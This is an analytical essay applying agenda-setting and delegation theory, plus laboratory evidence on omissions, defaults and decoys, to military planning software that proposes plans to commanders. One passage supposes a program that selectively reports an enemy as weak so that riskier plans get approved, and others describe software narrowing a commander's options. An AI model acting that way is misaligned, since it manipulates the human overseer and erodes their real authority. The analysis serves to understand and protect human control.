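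Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), trace the power of committees in Congress to the order in which members propose, amend and veto. They emphasize the last stage, the conference that reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill, because it lets committees adjust the result after the full chamber has voted. Software can likewise adjust a battle plan after the commander has amended it. If the commander moves a company and the software then recalculates every other assignment, the new assignments might undo much of what the commander wanted, so someone has to check them.

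### What three plans add to one

Suppose the setter offers three plans, at 70, 75 and 90. The commander prefers the fallback to both 75 and 90, so the choice is still between 70 and the fallback. The plans might pass the Army's test of being distinguishable and still give the commander no say over risk. A useful second plan would have to be below 70, and a setter who wants 80 and knows the commander's ideal has no reason to include one.

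The setter may offer variety on matters where it has no preference. Three plans that all have a risk level of 70 but cross the river at different places let the commander choose the crossing. How much discretion that gives depends on whether the commander cares more about the crossing or the risk.

The result changes when the setter does not know what the commander wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses a proposer who is unsure which proposals the other side would veto and can offer a menu instead of a single item. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its own ideal. This is true, for example, if the other side is always likelier to have a more cautious ideal than a bolder one across that range. On the risk scale, the menu would then run from 10 to 80, and the commander who got 70 from a well-informed setter would pick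 40. Under other conditions, the proposer offers only its own ideal and risks a veto.

A menu can also serve the setter without giving commanders what they want. Suppose the setter knows only that the commander's ideal is either 20 (cautious) or 60 (bold). The cautious commander accepts nothing above 30, so would reject an offer of 80 alone. If the setter offers plans at 30 and 80, the cautious commander takes 30 and the bold one takes 80. The outcomes differ by 50 points, yet neither commander gets their ideal, and the cautious one is no better off than with the fallback. This complicates testing a setter's power by giving several commanders the same menu. Large differences between their choices would show that the commander matters, but the setter could still be getting as much from each commander as that commander will accept.

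The setter's power therefore grows with its knowledge of the chooser. Developers could use a log of a commander's approvals and refusals to estimate what the commander wants (40) or what the commander will tolerate (70). The data might be much the same, but the effect on the commander would be quite different.

### Voting cycles and a single ranking

The most dramatic result about agendas mostly fails to transfer to one commander. Suppose three officers vote on the plans for the bridge:

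| Officer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road attack | Night fording | Helicopter assault |
| B | Night fording | Helicopter assault | Road attack |
| C | Helicopter assault | Road attack | Night fording |

By two votes to one, the road attack beats the fording, the fording beats the helicopters, and the helicopters beat the road attack, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair holds a vote on two plans and then sets the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. The chair can therefore get any result by choosing which plan to keep for the last vote.

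When options vary in two or more dimensions, such as risk and speed, there is almost never one that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that without such an option, majority preferences cycle through the entire space of options. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can then lead honest voters from any starting point to any other through a series of majority votes. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. The series can even end at an option that McKelvey calls Pareto dominated, meaning that some other option would be better for at least one voter and worse for none.

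Real chairs have much less power than this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that such control requires a chair with full knowledge of the voters, and voters who can tell nearly equal options apart and never look ahead. Moving a group from a central position to an extreme one typically takes an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing widely from side to side. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America also normally includes the status quo in the last vote, so the chair can do no better than make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), however, shows that with the wider range of agendas Congress actually uses, the setter has more influence than earlier theorists had found, even over strategic voters.

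If a single commander has a stable ranking, an agenda setter cannot change the choice by changing the order in which options are compared. A commander who prefers the road attack to the fording and the fording to the helicopters will choose the road attack in any order, because it wins every comparison it enters. A setter who wants a different result has to leave the road attack off the list.

Some commanders may not have a single ranking. Suppose the three rows of the table are three considerations in one person's mind, and that person prefers whichever plan wins on two of them. The cycle then returns. Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, found that the inconsistencies of people who choose this way stay within bounds. They represent each person's preferences with a circle, which is something like a blurred ideal point.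 One plan always beats another if it is closer to the circle's centre by more than twice the radius. If the radius is 5 points, the order of comparison can affect only choices between plans whose distances from the centre differ by 10 points or less. This is a result about logic, and only experiments can show whether tired people also favour the plan at the top of a screen.

### A score in place of a motive

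Romer and Rosenthal's model can apply to planning software, even though a program has no wishes, because the setter's wishes enter the model only as a ranking of proposals. A program ranks plans by a score, and if its ranking differs from the commander's, they have the kind of conflict the model requires. Romer and Rosenthal had sincere people in mind as setters, such as a school superintendent who believes that schooling matters to the community and so values every extra dollar. The weights in a program's score are also value judgments that somebody made, whether or not that person meant to influence any particular battle.

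A simple program lacks the setter's foresight. Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows the commander would refuse 80, so it offers 70. A program that just displays its top-scoring plan offers 80. The commander refuses, and the force ends up at 10, which is bad for the commander and even worse by the program's score.

Software could arrive at 70 without scheming in at least two ordinary ways. Developers may tune it on past approvals, so that it shows plans commanders tend to accept. Or the commander may supply the number. Task orders in CSBA's wargames included a risk tolerance. In a hypothetical version, if the commander entered 70 as the highest risk they could accept, and the score rose with risk up to 80, a program that maximised the score within the limit would return a plan at 70. The commander would have done better to enter something close to 40.

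The software that writes the plans may also supply the estimates the commander uses to judge them. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) let the setter choose what the other side learns before that side decides. They found that the setter gains by revealing part of the truth when the two sides' interests are likely to differ enough.

In an invented example, the enemy is weak on 3 nights out of 18 and strong on the other 15. The commander's ideal risk is 60 against a weak enemy and 0 against a strong one, which averages 10. The commander's loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, so under uncertainty only the average ideal matters. With a fallback of 10 and no report on the enemy, the commander accepts nothing bolder. With accurate reports, the setter would get its preferred risk of 80 on the three weak nights. Suppose instead that the program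 reports "weak" on those three nights and on one of the strong ones. Three of the four "weak" reports are true, so after one of them the commander's average ideal is 45 and the highest acceptable risk is 80. The setter then gets 80 on four nights instead of three, even if the commander knows exactly how often the reports are wrong.

### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the commander understands every plan perfectly but has limited options. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a chooser with limited knowledge. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

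In their model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. For each party, at least one project would be very bad. Studying takes effort and may fail. If the principal's study succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent's succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blind could land her with the very bad one. Approving without understanding is therefore her best choice, even though she knows that the agent's interests differ from hers. If neither study succeeds, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

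E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value of her favourite project, E and e are the chances that her study and the agent's succeed, and α is the share of B that she gets on average from the agent's favourite.

Suppose B is 100, the agent's study succeeds 90% of the time and α is 0.6. If the principal has only enough time for a 20% chance of understanding the projects, her expected benefit is about 63. She controls the outcome in 20% of cases and the agent in 72%. If more time raises her chance to 50%, her expected benefit rises to 77 and the agent's share falls to 45%, although her formal authority is the same.

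Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. They also mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive, when they can usually do little except approve. A commander who starts studying the terrain only when three finished plans arrive is in the same position.

The model also implies that a good agent makes the principal less careful. She gains B × (1 − αe) by understanding the projects, which is 46 with the numbers above. This gain falls to 10 if the agent always succeeds and his favourite gives her 90% of what she could have had. A busy commander is right to spend less time checking a program like that, and this increases the program's real authority. The danger is that the commander keeps checking this little after the program has become less reliable, or in a situation where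 it was never reliable.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This can be a reason to leave him alone. Overruling a program doesn't reduce its effort, so this reason mostly disappears, except where the commander's interference discourages the officers who work with the program.

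Formal authority has some value even for a principal who does not understand the projects. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one of three serious projects would harm her. If the agent has evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her which project is harmful. She still can't tell which of the other two is better for her. A commander could similarly demand checkable proof that a plan leaves enough fuel for a withdrawal, even without being able to rank the plans. The right to stop an operation under way also has some value, though when stopping has serious drawbacks, a commander will use it only to halt a large mistake.

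### Setting acceptance rules in advance

The commander with an ideal of 40 ended up with 70 because, once the offer was made, refusing it gained nothing. If the commander could credibly announce beforehand that they would refuse anything above 45, the setter would offer 45, because a higher offer would be refused and leave the outcome at 10.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, work out how much a rule of this kind is worth when nobody knows in advance which plans the search will find. Before the search, the principal announces a minimum value and promises to refuse any proposal worth less to her. An agent then draws n possible solutions at random, each with one value to the principal and possibly a quite different value to him. He proposes his favourite among the solutions that meet the minimum, and the principal never sees the others.

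They prove that, with the right bar, she gets on average at least half of what she would have got by choosing the best of the n solutions herself, however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. The proof borrows from the mathematics of gamblers who see prizes one at a time and must take one or move on. Let p be the chance that at least one solution clears the bar. Her average result is then at least

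p × bar + (1 − p) × (average best − bar)

With probability p, at least one solution clears the bar and she gets at least the bar, which accounts for p × bar. The rest is a cautious estimate of what she gets above the bar. It counts a solution's surplus only when no other solution clears the bar, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. Since the draws are independent, this happens with probability at least 1 − p. If she sets the bar so that p is one half, the two bar terms cancel, leaving half the average value of the best solution.

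Her guarantee improves when she has more information. If the two sides' values are unrelated, a suitable bar guarantees her about 63%. If she can also see what each proposal is worth to the agent, and sets a higher bar for those he likes most, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as n grows.

These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary cases can be much better. Suppose a program examines ten plans whose worth to the commander is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so that the best averages 91. The commander's average result would be:

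| Program's score | Commander accepts anything | Commander refuses anything below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite to the commander's ranking | 9 | 76 |
| Unrelated to the commander's ranking | 50 | 83 |

All ten plans would fall short of the bar about 3% of the time. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) later proved similar guarantees for a large class of problems where the agent must investigate uncertain possibilities before proposing anything.

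Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that a single proposal is enough in their setting. The principal can replace any more elaborate procedure, including one with a menu, by listing the outcomes it could produce and announcing that she will accept any of them. The agent will then propose the same outcome directly. This works because the principal has no private knowledge to add. Three plans are therefore better than one to the extent that the commander knows something the setter doesn't, such as that one company has never forded a river in the dark.

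The guarantee rests on assumptions that are hard for a commander to meet. The draws must be independent, and the principal must know how many there are and what range of values to expect. A program could easily report how many plans it examined, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg think knowing this number matters more than knowing what a proposal is worth to the agent. Independence is less likely, because one wrong guess about the enemy could ruin all ten plans.

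The principal also has to know what a proposal is worth to her once she sees it. A commander who relies on the program's own estimate of that value has hardly any protection, because an inflated estimate will make a bad plan appear to meet her threshold for approval.

In the model, refusal is worth zero and every proposal is worth at least that. The acceptance threshold that secures the general guarantee of one half may leave the principal with no solution half of the time. A firm looking for a merger can tolerate that, but a battalion under fire may not be able to. The guarantee is also an average over many searches, which offers little reassurance to an officer who has to make one decision.

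Finally, the principal has to keep her promise to refuse any plan above 45. At two in the morning, with a plan at 60 and a fallback of 10, a commander would be strongly tempted to break it. Higher headquarters could impose the rule, or the commander could enter 45 as a hard limit before planning starts, so that the software discards every riskier plan. Pruning would then serve the commander, but she would have to accept that on some nights the software will offer no plan at all.

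## Laboratory experiments on agendas, missing options and presentation

In the setter model, a commander whose ideal risk is 40 approves a plan at 70, because refusing it would leave them no better off. Experimenters have tested the model mostly on committees of students, who tend to hold out for something better. Psychologists have separately studied how one person handles an incomplete list of options, which is closer to a commander's position. People do worse at this task than the student committees do at theirs.

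### A flying club chooses its aircraft

The best-known test of an agenda took place outside the laboratory. Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, belonged to a large flying club whose members were about to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. Plott and Levine (1978) recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the rest, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. The two men had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Their earlier article, *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), reports that the club worked through the agenda and chose the fleet they had designed it to produce.

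By itself, the story is weak evidence because the club met once, under one agenda, and nobody knows which fleet it would have chosen under another. The preliminary discussions had also removed about 99.9% of the possible fleets already.

Levine and Plott then ran committees in the laboratory, paying students different amounts for different outcomes so that their preferences were known. The committees usually chose the option that the agenda was designed to produce. In 1978 they concluded that control of the agenda alone could decide the result within some range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

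Under Plott and Levine's agendas, members voted between sets of fleets, then between smaller sets within the winning set. Their model allows for voters who compare sets by the best option in each, by the worst, or by the average.

Grouping could also steer a single commander with a stable ranking, although the order of one-to-one comparisons cannot. Suppose there are four plans, with these values to the commander:

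- Night fording: 90
- Night boat crossing: 10
- Daylight road attack: 70
- Daylight helicopter assault: 60

If a planner first asks whether to go by night or by day, the night plans average 50 and the day plans 65. A commander who compares averages picks day and then the road attack, at 70. One who wants to avoid the worst plan does the same. If the planner first asks whether to use boats and aircraft, the plans without them (the fording and the road attack) average 80 and the plans with them average 35, so the commander does without them and then chooses the fording, at 90. Only a commander who looks for the best plan in each group gets the fording either way, and that requires knowing what is in the groups. Any planning program that made a commander choose a category before showing the plans would raise this problem.

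### Proposers who had to bargain

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, tested a closed rule on committees of five MBA students at the University of Chicago. Each committee had to agree on one point on a grid. Each member had a different ideal point and scored more the closer the committee's choice came to it. Students earned up to two points towards a course grade by outscoring those who held the same position on other committees, so nobody gained by lowering the scores of others on their own committee.

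Seven committees used ordinary majority rule, under which anyone could propose an amendment. Theory predicts that they will choose member 2's ideal, because a majority would reject any move away from it. Their choices were 2.2 units from it on average.

In other committees only one member, the convener, could make proposals. A majority still had to approve, and a committee that agreed on nothing got a fallback at least 341 units from everybody's ideal. Kormendi and Plott gave this power to member 4 in eight committees and to member 3 in five. The distances below follow from the points the committees chose:

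| Convener | Committees | Distance from the convener's ideal to the majority's point | Average distance from the convener's ideal to the committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 4 | 8 | 131 | 86 |
| Member 3 | 5 | 47 | 42 |

The sole right to propose clearly mattered for member 4, who on average pulled the result about a third of the way towards their own ideal. But Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who makes one final offer, would have done far better. Member 4's ideal was no more than 146 units from anyone else's, so every member should have preferred it to the fallback, and the setter would have proposed it and won unanimously. The most successful convener ended 49 units from that ideal, and in one committee all five members voted for the majority's point, so the convener gained nothing.

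Member 3 moved the result only about a ninth of the way. Five committees are too few to conclude much from this, and one of them adopted a point without the convener's vote. No experimenter attended the meetings, but Kormendi and Plott suspect that that committee's members misunderstood the convener's powers or that the convener chose to give them up.

The rules of the experiment explain much of the difference from the setter model. After a rejection, the convener could make another proposal, as often as they liked, and members could talk in between. A majority could therefore vote no and wait, knowing that the convener would also suffer if the committee fell back on a terrible result. Kormendi and Plott's theory predicted only that the choice would fall on the line between the majority's point and the convener's ideal. With member 4 as convener, the committees' choices were about 5 units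 from that line on average, but the line is 131 units long, so the theory is accurate partly because it allows so many outcomes.

In experiments reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) found that a monopoly on the agenda gave its holder a strong bargaining position, but not the power to impose its favourite option. They were testing the economist William Niskanen's argument that a bureau with control of the agenda could impose its favourite among all the options that a legislature prefers to the status quo.

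A planning program may control more than the agenda, because it often supplies the estimates too. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied expertise and agenda control separately in the same committee setting, and their initial results suggest that a monopoly on either one can give an outsider influence. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found in three-person committees that merely duplicating the bureau to create a rival proposer was not enough to remedy such influence. A second planning program might also not be enough for a headquarters, especially if both programs relied on the same model of the enemy.

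It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a single commander. Committee members can encourage each other to hold out, but a commander alone at a screen has nobody to do that. People choosing alone do sometimes refuse bad offers, though. *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) introduced the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse offers of less than a fifth, giving up a few dollars to punish somebody they think unfair. A commander whose force is in danger would risk much more by refusing, and might not see a program's proposal as unfair.

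Another form of agenda power depends on having several voters. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, used data from 225 students in committees of three. Each committee voted in turn on three proposals, each of which gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. If all members voted selfishly, every proposal would fail. But members often supported an early proposal, hoping the favour would be returned, so a chair who controlled only the order of the votes could gain by putting their own proposal first. This worked best when everyone could see how the others voted. Members who fared badly supported the chair's proposal less often, but not by enough to deter chairs. This advantage largely disappears when a single commander decides, because there are no votes to trade.

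### Causes left off a diagram

The committees knew what they were refusing, but the problem is harder when the chooser cannot see what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start and had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and, last, all other problems.

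People looked at the tree and estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the whole tree. Others saw one from which the experimenters had removed three branches, and anyone who noticed the gap should have moved those failures into "all other problems". People with the full tree put about 8 failures there. Among people without special knowledge of cars, the results for the two shorter trees were:

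| Branches removed | "All other problems" if people had made up for the gap | What people estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

People given incomplete fault trees accounted for only 16% of the missing failures with one tree and 28% with the other. The second tree left out the battery, which people given the full tree had considered the most likely cause of failure.

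Expertise seems to reduce the problem without removing it. Fischhoff and colleagues also tested experienced mechanics, who did better but still put back only about half of what they should have. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust completely.

People may overlook the gap because they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, which would be fairly reasonable. A commander could assume that a competent staff had considered a fording and found something wrong with it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the tree's source appeared. They attribute the bias mainly to availability, the tendency to judge things by how easily they come to mind. Uncertainty about which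 branch a cause belonged to could add to the problem. If they are right, telling commanders to distrust the program would help less than giving them something that brings the missing plans to mind.

The researchers compared estimates from people who saw different trees, but did not check those estimates against repair records. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think the whole problem was more important, so the longer tree may have led people to exaggerate some of the "missing" failures. The experiments establish that people's judgments depend on the list they see, but not that the longer list produces correct estimates.

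Planning a battle also differs from diagnosing a car, because commanders have to choose what to do as well as estimate causes. Suppose a program lists four ways in which a river crossing could fail and leaves out others that account for 40% of the risk. An officer who accounts for only half of the missing risk, as the mechanics did, would attribute 80% of the risk to the four listed dangers instead of 60%, and might commit too much of the reserve to guarding against them.

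Omissions may be even easier to miss in a menu of three plans, because it has no equivalent of the fault trees' "all other problems" branch, which reminded people that other causes existed.

### Good plans that nobody thinks of

People also miss good options when they have no menu to choose from. The decision laboratory whose researchers distinguished detecting a problem from thinking of actions later measured how well people think of actions. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, Gettys, Pliske, Manning and Casey (1987) asked students for actions that might solve realistic problems, such as a parking shortage at their university. The researchers pooled the answers to get a fuller picture of the possible actions. Compared with the pool, individual students left out many actions that were worth considering.

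This counts against human staffs as much as against commanders. Anyone who criticizes software for leaving out good plans has to compare it with what tired officers would have produced, not with a complete list.

A staff can pool its ideas, as the researchers pooled their students' answers. If five officers each have an independent 20% chance of thinking of a particular plan, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. But the chances are not independent when the officers attended the same schools and read the same order. If all five read "seize" as "fight for", the chance that any of them thinks of letting the garrison leave may be little better than one officer's.

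Missing options do less harm to people who know the situation well. In *Take the First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed 85 handball players videos that froze at a moment of decision. The players named the first option that came to mind, listed others and then chose. Their earlier options tended to be better than their later ones, so a player who had stopped at the first would often have done well. This agrees with Klein's account of experienced people who recognise a situation and act.

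Handball players have seen hundreds of similar attacks, and they learn within seconds whether a choice worked. Few officers have that much experience with an operation such as an opposed river crossing. An officer in a familiar situation may therefore lose little from a short list of options, or may not need one, but the same officer in an unfamiliar campaign depends much more on the options other people propose.

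### Defaults, positions and decoys

The agenda setter still has to present the plans that survive. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. A position effect occurs when people choose an option more often because of its place in a list. A decoy is an option that hardly anyone wants but that makes a similar, better option look more attractive.

The evidence for defaults is the strongest of the three. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% stayed in when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when they had to choose with no default. Most of the difference therefore came from the opt-in rule lowering agreement. The choice was hypothetical and took one click to change.

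Defaults also seem to affect experts making real decisions. In *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing*, Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a Connecticut health system that lowered the default quantity on its prescription form from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription after surgery fell from 30 to 20. Clinicians could still type any number, and at least half evidently did not accept 12. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since attitudes to opioids were changing anyway, but the setting is close to a commander's because a trained person, short of time, approves something that software has filled in.

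One of the best studies of position also involves experts. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails economists a weekly list of new papers in an order unrelated to their quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli, Gaule and Gruber, 2017) found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations over the next two years. The effect therefore extended to citations, which require more thought than clicks. An economist's choice differs from a commander's, though, because an economist can read several papers on the list, while a commander can usually carry out only one plan.

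Simon's satisficing explains why position might matter even to a careful person. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) offered students options worth different amounts of money, each written as a sum that took effort to work out. They recorded which option each student favoured from moment to moment, and the students' choices largely fitted satisficing.

Decoys are the least reliable of these tools, but a decision matrix may suit them unusually well. In the bridge example, the helicopter assault has 32 expected casualties and takes 7 hours. Suppose the staff adds a second helicopter plan with 35 expected casualties that takes 8 hours. It is worse than the first on both counts, so nobody should choose it. But it is not worse on both counts than the road attack or the night fording, so only the first helicopter plan looks like a clear winner beside it. This affects how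 a person compares the numbers, and is separate from the way a throwaway plan can change the arithmetic of a relative-value score.

Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated the decoy effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), with students choosing among products such as cars and beers. Dan Ariely gives another example in *Predictably Irrational* (2008). He offered 100 MIT students a magazine subscription, either online for $59 or print and online together for $125, and 32 chose the combined subscription. When another 100 students also saw a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 chose the combined subscription at the same price.

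Researchers then tested decoys with more lifelike options. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that the effect appears when numbers describe every feature of a product, but typically disappears when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room partly from a photograph. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2021) found no effect when people chose among real films.

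Huber and his colleagues replied that a decoy works only under certain conditions. For example, the chooser must be fairly undecided and notice that one option beats another outright. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the effect much narrower than its reputation suggests. Unfortunately, a staff's decision matrix fits these conditions rather well, because it reduces every plan to a row of numbers and the leading plans are often close. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, found a decoy effect among physicians choosing drugs for patients described on paper, so professional training does not rule it out. A commander who studies the map and talks to the company that has to ford the river is probably less likely to be swayed by a decoy than one who reads only the table.

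Time pressure may weaken decoy effects. *Testing the Effect of Time Pressure on Asymmetric Dominance and Compromise Decoys in Choice* (Pettibone, 2012) found that these effects grew as people had longer to decide, plausibly because people need time to notice that one option beats the decoy. This should not reassure a hurried commander about other effects of presentation, because someone with no time to compare plans has more reason to accept the default or the plan at the top.

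Adding a good option can also make people more likely to do nothing. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, sent 287 family doctors a case of a patient with a painful hip. Some doctors chose whether to start one new drug when referring the patient to a specialist, and others could start either of two. Those offered two drugs were 19 percentage points less likely to start any drug, apparently because they found it hard to justify picking one over the other. For a commander with a poor fallback, two nearly equal plans could therefore be worse than one if choosing between them delays the decision.

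### The dispute over averages

Researchers who combine the results of such studies disagree sharply about how much presentation matters. Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies of choice architecture, the way options are presented. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would raise one option's share from 50% to about 67% if people would otherwise split evenly between two options.

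Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction and got an average effect of 0.04, which would move an even split only to about 52%.

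The title of the reanalysis overstates its results. The correction has to estimate what unpublished studies found, and different methods give different estimates. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a great deal, and that the evidence on changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, was inconclusive rather than negative. An average across default settings, reminder letters and calorie labels is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, had found an average effect of 0.68 across 58 studies of defaults, but the effects varied widely, and some defaults did nothing or backfired.

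*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all the trials that two American "nudge units" had run, published or not. These 126 trials raised the share of people taking the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The units mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, and seldom changed a default. Their results are therefore good evidence about the effects of persuasive messages, but weaker evidence about what happens when software fills in the answer.

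### Removing a plan or moving it down the list

Researchers have studied how options are presented far more than what happens when options are left out, but the evidence that omission affects decisions is firmer. No experiment is needed to show that a commander who may only accept or reject the plans on a menu cannot choose one that is missing. Several groups of researchers have also found that people fail to allow for what a list leaves out, and this holds for mechanics judging cars. By contrast, defaults are powerful in some settings and ineffective in others, and decoys often fail when the options are not shown as rows of numbers.

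The bridge example illustrates how much more removing an option can matter than changing how the options are presented. Suppose half of all commanders would choose the night fording, with 20 expected casualties, and half the helicopter assault, with 32. If the staff drops the fording and everyone takes the helicopters, expected casualties rise by 6 on average. If the staff keeps the fording but presents the helicopters more favourably, an effect as large as Mertens and colleagues' average would add 2 casualties, and one as small as Maier and colleagues' would add 0.2. A strong default could add more than either, but no more than 6, because at worst every commander would choose the helicopters.

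The figure of 6 is based on the assumption that commanders do not ask for a fording themselves. None of the experiments described here used military officers. The closest substitutes were the mechanics and doctors, who answered questions on paper about a single case. An officer who has walked along the river may think of the ford even if the screen does not show it. The fault-tree results suggest that experience makes this more likely, but that it would be unwise to count on it.

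## Experiments with machines that propose options to people

In the early 1990s, American researchers gave airline pilots a planning computer and varied whether and when it proposed a route. The experiment is old and the computer was crude, but the subjects were experts making a risky decision. The pilots thought aloud, so the researchers could see how a suggestion affected both their search for a route and their choice.

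### Pilots and an early suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each case the pilot had just taken off on an imaginary flight when a storm threatened the planned route. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the software:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, times and altitudes.
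- On request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

Pilots could draw their own routes in all three versions, so in the setter model's terms they all worked under an open rule.

One case tested what happens when the computer's plan is poor. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms were scattered across the route. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might have merged. One of the ten sketchers chose that route, as did three of the pilots who could request a route and four of those who got one automatically.

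In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

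The first case is firmer evidence that a proposal changes what people choose. The computer proposed a reasonable route north of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the two more helpful versions took that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own routes. Six of the ten flew farther north to leave more room. Four of the ten also worked out routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

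Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to the work each version required. Pilots who sketched the route had to build it one leg at a time. Where the route could turn south, they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots saw a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers hadn't predicted this result, and they admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast much as those pilots did.

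An early suggestion did not always make pilots search less. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five sketchers and three pilots with the on-request version. Several of the nine drew a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then accepted the computer's route without asking whether the storms beside it might grow. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots had come to treat the suggestion as a fallback once they found a fault in another plan. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

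The computer's help also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. The paper concluded that a computer's early recommendation can change how experts assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. Leaving the final choice to an expert is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the recommendation has already affected the judgment that is supposed to catch its faults.

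Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. They also warned that users might fixate on these routes and miss a better one.

### Choosing within a machine's limits

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a system that people could not ignore, unlike the pilots' computer. It forbids some actions and makes the person choose among the rest. People did much better with it than without it.

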